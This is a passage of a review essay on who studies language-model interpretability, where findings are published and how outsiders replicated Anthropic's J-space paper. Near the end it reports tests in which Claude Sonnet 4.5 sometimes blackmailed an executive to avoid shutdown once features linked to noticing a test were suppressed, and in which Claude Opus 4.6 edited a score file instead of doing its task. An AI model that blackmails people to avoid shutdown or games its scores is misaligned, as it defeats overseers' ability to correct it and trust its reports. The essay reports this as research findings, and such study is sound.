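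NDIF's operators choose which models to keep loaded, and users need the developer's authorisation for models that require it. The service does not offer Claude or GPT-4. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could run the same software on their own servers without giving away any weights, so access to those models depends on the companies' agreement.

### Do findings carry over to other models?

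Model choice would matter much less if similar features and circuits appeared in different models, as Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020. Researchers could then study GPT-2, which takes little compute to run, in place of a frontier model.

Some evidence suggests that findings from one model can apply to others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed one type of attention head through the training of several small Pythia models. The heads developed similarly when training started from different random weights, and their milestones were highly correlated across models, with slight differences in timing. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites earlier findings that similar algorithms recur at different model sizes, although different components carry them out, and that some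 similarities extend to Mamba, a non-Transformer architecture. The paper's own method learns a map from the important components of one model to those of another, so that researchers can predict a circuit in the second model without searching for it from scratch.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is less encouraging about whether findings transfer between models. It compares models using CKA, a measure that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry and 0 when they have nothing in common. Models were very similar in the layers before they settled on an answer (0.875) and quite different in the layers after that (0.274). The paper therefore predicts that findings about how models process their input, such as induction heads, should transfer, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. This prediction still needs testing, because two models can arrange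 their activations differently and still follow the same procedure.

The same paper compares two designs for attention heads. In the older one, used in GPT-2 and Pythia, each head has its own full set of weights. In the newer one, used in Llama 3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, groups of heads share some of their weights. Intervening on the single most influential head changed the answer in 43–63% of cases in models with the older design, but in only 20% with the newer one. Research built on GPT-2 may therefore have overestimated how much individual heads do.

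A direct replication gives similar evidence. An earlier study examined what GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned, and found that particular attention heads specialise in one side of the conflict. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the experiments on both models and then on Llama 3.1 8B, where the heads were much less specialised. Llama's newer attention design may be the reason, though the models also differ in their training data. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Pythia 6.9B is nearly as large.

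Some behaviours hardly exist in small models. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing verse, considers possible rhymes before it begins the line. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this kind of planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that it increased with model size. A group whose GPUs can hold only the smallest of these models might find no planning there and wrongly conclude that language models in general don't plan ahead.

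Researchers can examine nearly everything in a small model, which is an advantage whether or not the findings transfer to larger ones. Even so, explanations of small models may later prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learned group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. One team explained how the networks worked, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

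This evidence suggests that simple mechanisms early in processing often recur across models, but the exact components do not. The findings about individual attention heads in GPT-2 need checking on newer designs. None of these comparisons includes a closed frontier model.

### Depending on a few suppliers

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, and researchers increasingly use them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) tracked model use in 157,446 papers from all the sciences. Among papers that used several model families, Llama's share fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in the first half of 2026. By then, Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 62.1% of these papers, and models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, appeared in 26.2%.

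Much of this growth comes from China. Among 2026 papers that used only one model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Papers with no visible link still used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. The pattern may differ in interpretability, where Gemma Scope gives researchers a reason to choose Gemma that chemists and economists don't have.

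Depending on an open-weight supplier is safer than depending on a closed one in at least one respect. Dong and colleagues point out that a developer can't withdraw or alter weights that people have already downloaded. Of the 20,575 NLP papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% used at least one that the company had shut down by June 2026.

Research on open-weight models depends on companies continuing to release suitable ones. Meta, Alibaba or Google could stop publishing weights, skip the sizes that fit on a university's GPUs, or release only the assistant version. Outside researchers could still repeat existing work, but the models they studied would fall further behind the frontier each year. Heavy use of one model family also makes it easy to mistake that family's quirks for general facts. Dong and colleagues make this argument about OpenAI, whose models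 appear in 95% of the closed-model papers, and it would apply equally to a field that worked mostly on Qwen.

One advantage of concentrating on a few shared models is that results are comparable. If two groups test different methods on different models, nobody can tell whether the methods or the models caused the difference. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark therefore uses a fixed set of four models and a public leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community-wide competition based on this benchmark, with one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores the variables it computes with.

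This is a good argument for comparing methods on the same models, but it doesn't justify using only small models from companies. The benchmark's four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, from OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and Meta. Adding an OLMo model and one very large model accessed through NDIF would keep the results comparable and show whether the method that works best on a model with half a billion parameters still works best on one with several hundred billion.

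## Which questions do company and university researchers study?

A group's choice of model limits the questions it can study, but many remain. Two groups with the same copy of Gemma 2 could use it to study how a model keeps track of plurals or whether it represents deception. To compare the questions that companies and universities choose, researchers have to sort many papers by both topic and employer. Two studies have done this for AI safety, with interpretability as one of several topics, though one of them covers only companies. A third study sorted interpretability papers, but by research field rather than employer.

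### Safety papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the research on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined safe development as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included papers that a company had put on its website or whose first author listed the company as an employer. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the single category that fit best.

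| Category | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgements | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turning weights into concepts people can understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Performance on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Whether models try to gain resources or control | 3 |
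| Honest AI | Getting models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | New kinds of system that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms | Small demonstrations of deception and similar faults | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

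Mechanistic interpretability came second, with 24% of the papers, but most of those came from one company. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 papers, although their tables list 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version of the study, which missed some papers because of a coding error. If 19 is correct, Anthropic published between 63% and 74% of them, depending on who published the two extra papers, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published only five to seven in 31 months. The 24% is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's interests than of what AI companies generally want to study.

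The rule about first authors excludes many collaborations. Most joint papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's count had an academic first author, and this data set would include such a paper only if a company put it on its website. The study also excludes papers that Google Brain, another Google research group, published before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

Unpublished work is missing too, probably more in some categories than in others. Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness research could help attackers. If companies withhold more of their robustness research than of their interpretability research, interpretability makes up a smaller share of all their safety work than of their published work.

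The zeros in the table are weak evidence of neglect. If the companies devoted 3.7% of their safety papers to a topic, a random set of 80 papers would still include none on it about one time in twenty, because (1 − 0.037)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05. Under the same assumption of random sampling, the 95% range for mechanistic interpretability is about 16% to 34%. DeepMind had published papers on how AI systems interact, but none was specifically about safety.

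That last restriction also affects interpretability. A company paper on how a model represents grammar would probably not have counted as relevant to safety, and the list has no category for explaining a decision to the person it affects. The 80 papers can't show whether companies neglect linguistics or ordinary users, because the selection rules would have excluded most such work.

### Five companies and six universities

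Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, added universities to the comparison. They gathered 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

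The companies produced 255 safety papers and the universities produced 438, counted by fractional authorship. Safety makes up about a sixth of the companies' research on generative AI and an eighth of the universities'.

One of the eight safety categories, "interpretability and transparency", is wider than interpretability alone. It covers methods for explaining a model's behaviour and clarifying its decisions, as well as efforts to make AI systems more accountable. It appears to rank fourth among the companies by both papers and citations, judging by the order of the categories in Strauss and colleagues' charts. Testing and alignment rank above it on both measures. Privacy and security is third by papers, and ethics and bias is third by citations.

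The fourth-place category can have at most a quarter of the companies' 255 papers, or about 63. The true number is probably well below that, because testing and alignment make up so much of the companies' output. The numbers for single institutions are very small. Only 27 of the 88 combinations of institution and category contain at least ten papers, and the other 61 contain about 170 in total, an average of fewer than three each. One or two papers could easily change a ranking of individual universities by their interpretability output.

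Strauss and colleagues write that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics. That is overstated if the category ranks third by citations in the companies' research, though older papers may account for many of those citations.

### How the sorting affects the result

To find safety papers, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "interpretability", then used a language model to check whether each paper was about safety. The word list does not include "probing" or "circuits". Either step could exclude a study of how BERT represents sentence structure, so the method probably misses much of the older NLP community's work.

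A language model also chose each paper's category from its title and abstract. The study calls the model OpenAI's o3-mini in some places and GPT-4o mini in others, and reports no check of the labels against human judgement. Each paper received only one label. The alignment category explicitly includes deception, testing includes auditing, and bias has its own category. A paper that used a sparse autoencoder to look for deception could easily count as alignment, and one that traced gender bias to particular attention heads could count as ethics. The interpretability category therefore misses papers from both companies and universities, in unknown proportions.

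The choice of universities matters at least as much. None of the seven organisers of the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop worked at any of the study's six universities, and the team behind NNsight and NDIF is led from Northeastern, which is also not among them. The study has no separate group for nonprofits such as EleutherAI or start-ups such as Goodfire. Comparing the largest companies with a few well-known American universities is a reasonable way to study generative AI, but it samples academic interpretability poorly.

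The team also collected company and university publications differently. OpenAlex, the main database, contained no Anthropic papers, so the team took Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from their websites, including research blog posts. It did not do the same for university groups, so a finding posted on Anthropic's site could count as a paper, while a similar post on a doctoral student's personal site would not.

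The companies look far more influential when measured by citations than by number of papers. Across all their generative AI research, the companies' papers average 78 citations and the universities' 22. But a single paper can greatly change an institution's total. A 2022 OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues, on training models with human feedback, has about 13,000 citations, roughly as many as the University of Washington's 433 papers combined (13,010). The data set contains only an earlier version of the OpenAI paper, which has no citations. Including the missing citations would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700.

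After trying to control for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimate that a company paper has about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 2% for a university paper. Citation counts can't separate the causes of this difference. Some of it may be due to better research or better equipment, and some is surely due to visibility, because the maker of ChatGPT already has a large audience when it publishes a paper.

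Strauss and colleagues published the study in the peer-reviewed journal IEEE Access in 2026. They reported the same 1,178 safety papers and the same main finding, that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing.

### Newer and larger counts

Two newer mappings cover many more papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* identifies 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and uses a classifier to divide them into 17 topics. Interpretability is the largest topic over the whole period, although it ranks fourth in the company data. Differences in categories help explain this. The newer mapping has separate topics for alignment training, scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people can't easily judge) and tests of dangerous abilities, while Strauss and colleagues group most of that work into two broad categories,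 alignment and testing. The newer mapping therefore compares interpretability with smaller topics, which raises its rank.

The same project searched the full text of the safety papers for the organisations, training programmes and funders behind them, and it distinguishes the authors' employers from the groups they thank. This could help separate the influence of AI companies from that of the philanthropists who fund overlapping research. The data are public, so anyone could use them to compare company and university work on interpretability.

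*Whose Safety?* (2026) compares research on safety with research on ethics, by year and by venue, across 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers, NLP conferences 21.1%, and conferences on ethics and society 2.5% (1,708 papers). Machine learning conferences would largely determine a pooled result, so a comparison that includes bias research must be made separately for each venue. These figures describe AI research as a whole, not interpretability.

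### Explanations for developers and for everyone else

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, studied interpretability directly and asked who needs explanations and what they need explained. Both work at the Technion in Israel, and Google's Gemma Academic Program supported their research. They searched an academic database for papers on interpreting language technology, found 14,676, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to discard the irrelevant ones, which left 2,009. The model then labelled each paper's field and method. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and found that 96% of those marked relevant were in fact relevant and that over 90% of the labels for each property were correct, which makes their labels more trustworthy than those in the safety study.

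The table lists the main interpretability methods for 2023–24, divided by what each one explains, and gives each method's share of the interpretability papers that used a large language model. Feature attribution scores how much each word of the input affected the output. LIME and SHAP are popular software packages that do this without looking inside the model. A natural language explanation is the model's own written account of its answer.

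| Method | NLP papers | Papers from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language explanation | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| Feature attribution | 19.4% | 24.3% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Probing | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Self-explaining models | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Counterfactuals (changing the input and comparing answers) | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| LIME or SHAP | 3.3% | 4.3% |

The percentages in the right-hand column fit a total of only 115 papers, so the 2.6% for mechanistic interpretability would be three papers. Four more seem to come from about 160 papers in other fields that did not use a large language model. A total of seven is enough to show that mechanistic work was rare outside NLP, since the NLP rate of about 13% would have produced around 36, but it is too small to show a trend or to compare fields such as medicine and economics.

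Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models care less about what happens inside them. Ease of use also affects which methods they choose, since LIME and SHAP come with good software and instructions, while tracing a circuit takes specialist skill. Other fields also differ in the explanations they need. In healthcare, two-thirds of the papers explained single decisions, which suits a doctor treating a particular patient. In neuroscience, three-quarters looked for general patterns and 64% used probes, often to compare a model's activations with brain activity.

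The study did not record employers, so this result does not show a division between companies and universities. The NLP column includes both sectors, since industry authors are common in that field. The column for other fields includes many university researchers, who show little interest in model internals.

### Doctors, loan applicants and other users

The safety study provides a rough test of whether companies neglect particular groups of users. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers, including those outside safety and interpretability, for words linked to eight areas of risk. Companies wrote 30% of all these papers, and the last column shows how many they would have written in each area at that rate.

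| Area | University papers | Company papers | Company papers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 18 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gaps in medicine and misinformation are real in these data, since chance alone would produce either less than 1% of the time. The evidence for a gap in finance is weaker, since chance would produce one as large about one time in ten. The companies published about as much on behaviour, advertising, disclosure and copyright as expected from their overall share, and more than expected on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors.

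Even the gap in medicine depends on the measure. There are 53 university papers and only nine company papers, but the company papers have more citations (1,239 against 880). The search also used only the words "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" for medicine, and "finance" and "financial" for finance, so it could have missed a paper on explaining a scan to a patient or a refused loan to the applicant.

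The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, draws a stronger conclusion than these counts support. According to the summary, 96% of the companies' safety research addresses only concerns that arise before release, such as alignment, benchmarking and interpretability. The remaining 4% comes from the keyword search, which found 67 company papers among 1,527 on generative AI of every kind, not just safety. Interpretability also isn't confined to the period before release, because a company can run probes on a model while customers are using it.

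There is good evidence that other fields rarely look inside models, but no direct evidence that companies do less than universities to explain decisions to the people affected. The explanation those fields most often get from a large language model is one the model writes itself. Calderon and Reichart find the rapid spread of these self-written explanations concerning because researchers still dispute their reliability. Claude, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it does addition.

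### Four research programmes compared

Paper counts are little help in identifying the questions studied within a category, so it helps to compare individual groups. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have two of the best-known company teams, and their aims differ. Anthropic has put much of its effort into finding features and circuits in its own commercial models. Delaney and colleagues cite the example of a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which found features for unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking. Turning some features up or down changed the model's behaviour, though Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that this showed only that the method might plausibly be useful for safety. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind prioritises measurable progress on safety problems over full reverse engineering.

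University groups differ just as much. The NNsight and NDIF team concentrates on tools that other researchers can use to study their own questions. At the Technion, Calderon and Reichart want researchers to say who an explanation is for and to publish software that people without technical training can use. They also ask for models designed to be understandable from the start and for more methods that explain a decision through concepts instead of single words. Only 2% of the papers they studied used concept-based methods.

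Company and university researchers differ most clearly in how often they study a particular product. A company that wants to know whether Claude or Gemini might deceive its users has the weights and must decide whether to release the model. University researchers more often ask how a kind of model works in general, or whether an explanation is faithful to the model and useful to its reader. Graichen and colleagues reviewed hundreds of studies on syntax alone.

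But there are many exceptions to this division. Anthropic studied how a model names the capital of Texas, writes rhymes and adds numbers, work that had no obvious commercial use and would suit a university laboratory. The features the company found in 2024 included some related to bias, a subject that Strauss and colleagues associate mainly with universities. Probes began as a tool of academic linguistics, and Nanda now recommends them for safety. Academics organised the BlackboxNLP competition on finding circuits, the structures that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic made famous.

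Causal theory is harder to assign to either companies or universities. Calderon and Reichart count only 5.2% of NLP interpretability papers as causal, mainly thinking of methods that estimate how a concept such as a writer's gender changes the model's answer. About 12% of the papers were mechanistic. Strictly speaking, all the mechanistic papers would be causal, so at least half of them either didn't meet the definition or were mislabelled. Switching off the Texas features and watching the answer change is certainly a causal experiment. Counting such work as non-causal would make causal questions look like a neglected academic speciality, when both Anthropic and the universities study them.

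## How does company involvement change what gets published, and where?

A company that has run an interpretability experiment also decides whether and where to publish the result. It can put the work on its own website, post it on a forum, or submit it to a peer-reviewed conference. The choice affects who checks the work before readers see it, what code and data come with it, and who can repeat it. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic published a paper about Claude on its own site, and outsiders soon posted their tests of it on a forum.

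### On the company's own site

Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread. They wanted to know which words a model's activations make it more likely to produce, including words it never writes. For the activations h at a given layer, they calculated how a tiny change would alter the activations at the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gave them one matrix, J, for each layer. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, then scores every token in the model's vocabulary:

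scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit lens, an older tool, leaves out J and treats a middle layer as if it were the last.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes Claude completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens picks out "spider" partway through the computation, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such patterns the J-space and compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts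 it to many specialised systems.

Anthropic invited seven experts to respond to the paper, but no outside editor could accept or reject it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains the signed responses. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the team was still revising the paper.

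Some of Dehaene and Naccache's queries led to new experiments. They objected that the team had not shown all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which they regard as a signature of conscious access in the brain. The team then gave Claude ambiguous evidence and found that the early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot, since human working memory holds three or four. Further analysis suggested that the 25 amounted to roughly six coherent ideas.

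A good referee does much the same. Anthropic chose these commentators, though, and none of them could have stopped publication, but readers can see who objected and to what. For instance, the four commentators who study AI consciousness wrote that the case for a global workspace "is not conclusive".

The paper comes with an interactive viewer, code for the core methods, and a demonstration on Neuronpedia that uses open-weight models. Anyone can therefore use the method on a model they can download, but only Anthropic and people it gives access can repeat the experiments on Claude.

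The same site carries much rougher work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". Someone who cites an article from the site without checking which kind it is could easily give a preliminary result too much weight.

### On a forum

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the seven commentators, also posted his response on LessWrong as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Review on LessWrong happens mostly in public, after publication. One reader replied with a summary of tests and judged the output legible but "not yet proven better than word counter".

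Authors on a forum decide whether to include code or data. Moderators do some screening, but not the kind a scientific referee does. *Small models have a global workspace*, a LessWrong post about the same paper, appears under the forum's rule against text that a language model wrote or edited, which suggests that moderators turned it down. A post can break that rule and still report a sound experiment.

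Researchers can publish quickly on forums, including failed replications that conference reviewers might find too small or too dull. But readers have to judge an unknown author's experiment without knowing whether anyone competent has checked it.

### At a conference

Conference reviewers can reject a paper before it is published. At the main machine learning and NLP conferences, authors are supposed to be anonymous to reviewers, which would be difficult for a paper on the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have written it. The format would also be a problem, since ACL conferences limit the main text of a long paper to eight pages, and Gurnee and colleagues' paper has at least 88 figures, some of them interactive.

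Conferences generally encourage but don't require authors to release code. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments even when they have the code, and they could not rerun experiments on Claude's internals without its weights. Peer review might improve the argument of a paper about a closed model, but it wouldn't make the experiments easier to repeat.

These difficulties are smaller for work on open-weight models. Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope, its free set of sparse autoencoders, appeared at the 2024 BlackboxNLP workshop, and anyone can download both the autoencoders and the models. A company can therefore publish at conferences when it is willing to study models that outsiders can also use.

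### Where the habit of self-publishing came from

The Transformer Circuits thread takes much of its style from Distill, the online journal that published OpenAI's Circuits articles. Distill reviewed papers but also encouraged interactive figures and exploratory work. It stopped publishing in July 2021, when its volunteer editors reported burnout and said they were no longer sure authors needed a journal when they could publish their work themselves. Anthropic's thread began five months later. By then many of the people involved had already worked outside the conference system, so Anthropic didn't have to persuade them to do so.

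The wider mechanistic interpretability community had similar habits for different reasons. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it used LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord, Slack and invitation-only workshops. They add that ACL's preprint rules, since relaxed, discouraged some mechanistic researchers from submitting to its conferences.

Some members of the community argued against publishing at all. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 post by Hobbhahn and Chan for the argument that interpretability research could advance dangerous AI capabilities. If researchers learn why a model works, engineers may be able to use that knowledge to build a stronger one before anyone knows how to make it safe.

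The J-space paper shows how directly an explanation of a model can lead to a way of training it. Because Claude's internal computations seemed to go through words it might say later, the team trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved less dishonestly in their tests, even though they had not trained its behaviour in the task itself. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a general-purpose training technique, so others could try it for purposes besides honesty.

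The argument for secrecy is weaker when a company withholds a finding only from outsiders, because the company can still use it to improve its own models while independent researchers can't check it for mistakes. The argument also depends heavily on whether the result would help competitors build stronger systems more than it would help others make existing ones safer. Others in the community argued for closer contact with academics, and by 2023 mechanistic interpretability researchers were publishing at conferences more often.

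### What companies hold back

Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing are the best documented. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays the scientists' explanation that the company wanted to protect its competitive edge. The CEO in the headline, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, has a business interest in open research because her start-up builds AI tools for scientists.

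DeepMind's publication rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites a Financial Times report that work also became harder to publish if it might expose weaknesses in a product or reveal a commercially valuable technique. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

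Neither account mentions interpretability, and DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2 and let Nanda publish new results in his commentary. But a paper reporting a fault found by examining Gemini's internals would fit the description of what had become harder to publish. Nanda wrote that he wants to use the J-lens when auditing Gemini, so DeepMind may soon have results of this kind.

The rules may also have led staff to leave. Zeki Data, which tracks the movement of technical workers, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. The current and former employees who spoke to Fortune mainly gave other reasons for departures, including rivals' pay offers, low morale and shares in companies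 about to go public. Zeki's figures cover AI research and engineering as a whole and don't isolate the effect of the publication rules.

Few AI start-ups publish much in conventional form. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, describes a preprint by John Ioannidis and his team at Stanford. The team looked for papers whose first or corresponding author worked for any of the 317 AI start-ups valued at over $1 billion that had existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half of the companies had no such papers. Of OpenAI's approximately 4,500 employees, eight had five or more.

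The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, so it would miss most of what Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. It also measures how little these companies publish, not whether they publish less than before. In NLP, industry authors still appeared on more than a third of papers in 2024, slightly below the 2022 peak. No comparable series seems to exist for company interpretability papers, so it is unclear whether they have become rarer.

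### Commerce, safety and time

Companies may publish less for different reasons that outsiders can't easily tell apart. The commercial reason is the easiest to document. In the China Science Daily report, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cites Google's 2017 Transformer paper as an example. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays to use them.

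Trade secrets can also affect what outsiders publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about revealing such secrets.

DeepMind's embargo fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. A technique that is dangerous today will probably still be dangerous in six months, unless the company uses that time to build a defence, while a commercial lead may be gone by then. Companies also have fewer safety reasons to keep interpretability research secret than research in some neighbouring fields, such as attacks that get past a model's safeguards.

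Lack of time can have the same effect without secrecy. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, points out in the China Science Daily report that peer review can take months or years and that start-ups work much faster, so they publish their research as blog posts. Anthropic says it includes some minor findings in its updates because the team is unlikely ever to write a paper about them. The payroll study of AI researchers found that those who move to industry publish far fewer papers afterward, and any of these three reasons could contribute to the drop.

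### What outsiders found when they repeated the work

Nanda's commentary includes the most detailed replication of the J-space paper. He and two MATS fellows, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, ran it on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens instead of 1,000 prompts, since Anthropic's own tests had shown that ten worked almost as well.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
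|---|---|
| Changing which word the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Looking for distinct bands of layers | Similar bands, less clearly separated |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Facts that take several steps | Unclear |
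| Poetry | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

The result for multi-step facts is unclear. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the model first identifies France and then looks up its capital, replacing "France" in the middle layers should change the answer. But the patterns for "France" and "Paris" may be so similar that replacing one partly replaces the other, so the answer might change for that reason instead. In the relevant layers of Claude, replacing the intermediate step worked better than replacing the answer, which supports a two-step process. In Qwen, replacing the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects his team's questions were too easy.

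Nanda thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model. That is plausible, but the arithmetic experiment was among those he had found most convincing in the original paper. He still considers the core claims replicated. He works for a competitor of Anthropic, but he also co-wrote an early Anthropic paper and received an advance draft of this one, so he was neither hostile nor a complete outsider.

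*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a clearer failure, in which the J-lens did worse than the older logit lens on all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and on 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The one layer where it did better was nearly a tie, with ranks of 220 and 221. Five further checks, including one with more data, did not reverse the result.

*Small models have a global workspace* offers a possible explanation for the failure on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The post reports tests, run on a desktop computer, in which some small models had a workspace, depending on whether their developers used modern training methods rather than on their size. If this explanation is right, the failure limits where the J-lens works but doesn't contradict the findings on Claude. However, the post has had little vetting, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

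Others can test the explanation with fairly little compute. solarkyle has released ready-made lenses for five open-weight models, along with the raw test results, in *jspace lenses*. Nanda's team also tried the method on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour with four prompts on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. These replications are possible because Anthropic published its method in detail, but they can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude.

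### Is it research or promotion?

Critics complain that company research also works as advertising. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller points to Anthropic's post about emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller argues that bias enters through emphasis and tone, but does not accuse the company of making up results. Moller also objects that each finding implies that the company understands its product and can be trusted to keep it under control.

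In *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, Newport (2026) makes the broader accusation that the leading companies' warnings about their own technology are a campaign to win public support for letting them take the lead. Moller's more specific argument is more useful here because Newport's essay is about company announcements in general, not interpretability research.

Anthropic's publications on the J-space offer some evidence that company involvement affects how findings are presented. The company's summary says that Nanda's commentary includes "an independent replication of some of our findings". That description is accurate but leaves out the two experiments that failed to replicate. The summary also describes the J-lens as showing what Claude is "thinking but not saying", although it later acknowledges that the method is imperfect and that the experiments do not show whether Claude has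 experiences.

The same publications include unflattering results. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Unmodified, the model never resorted to blackmail, but it sometimes did when the team suppressed its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it had detected a test. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but cautions that suppressing these patterns may also stop the model from writing the words, which could itself change its behaviour. Anthropic also reports that during a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system it was supposed to work on.

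Moller answers that if a model's worst faults are hidden, the people who can look inside it become indispensable, so even bad news can add to a company's authority. This is partly right, but if good and bad results both count as promotion, no published result could count against the claim. Knowing which findings companies decided not to publish would be more informative. The reported rules at DeepMind are a better reason for concern than a button on a web page, because such rules can affect whether findings reach readers at all. Moller also has something to promote, since the essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to a new publication about who explains AI.

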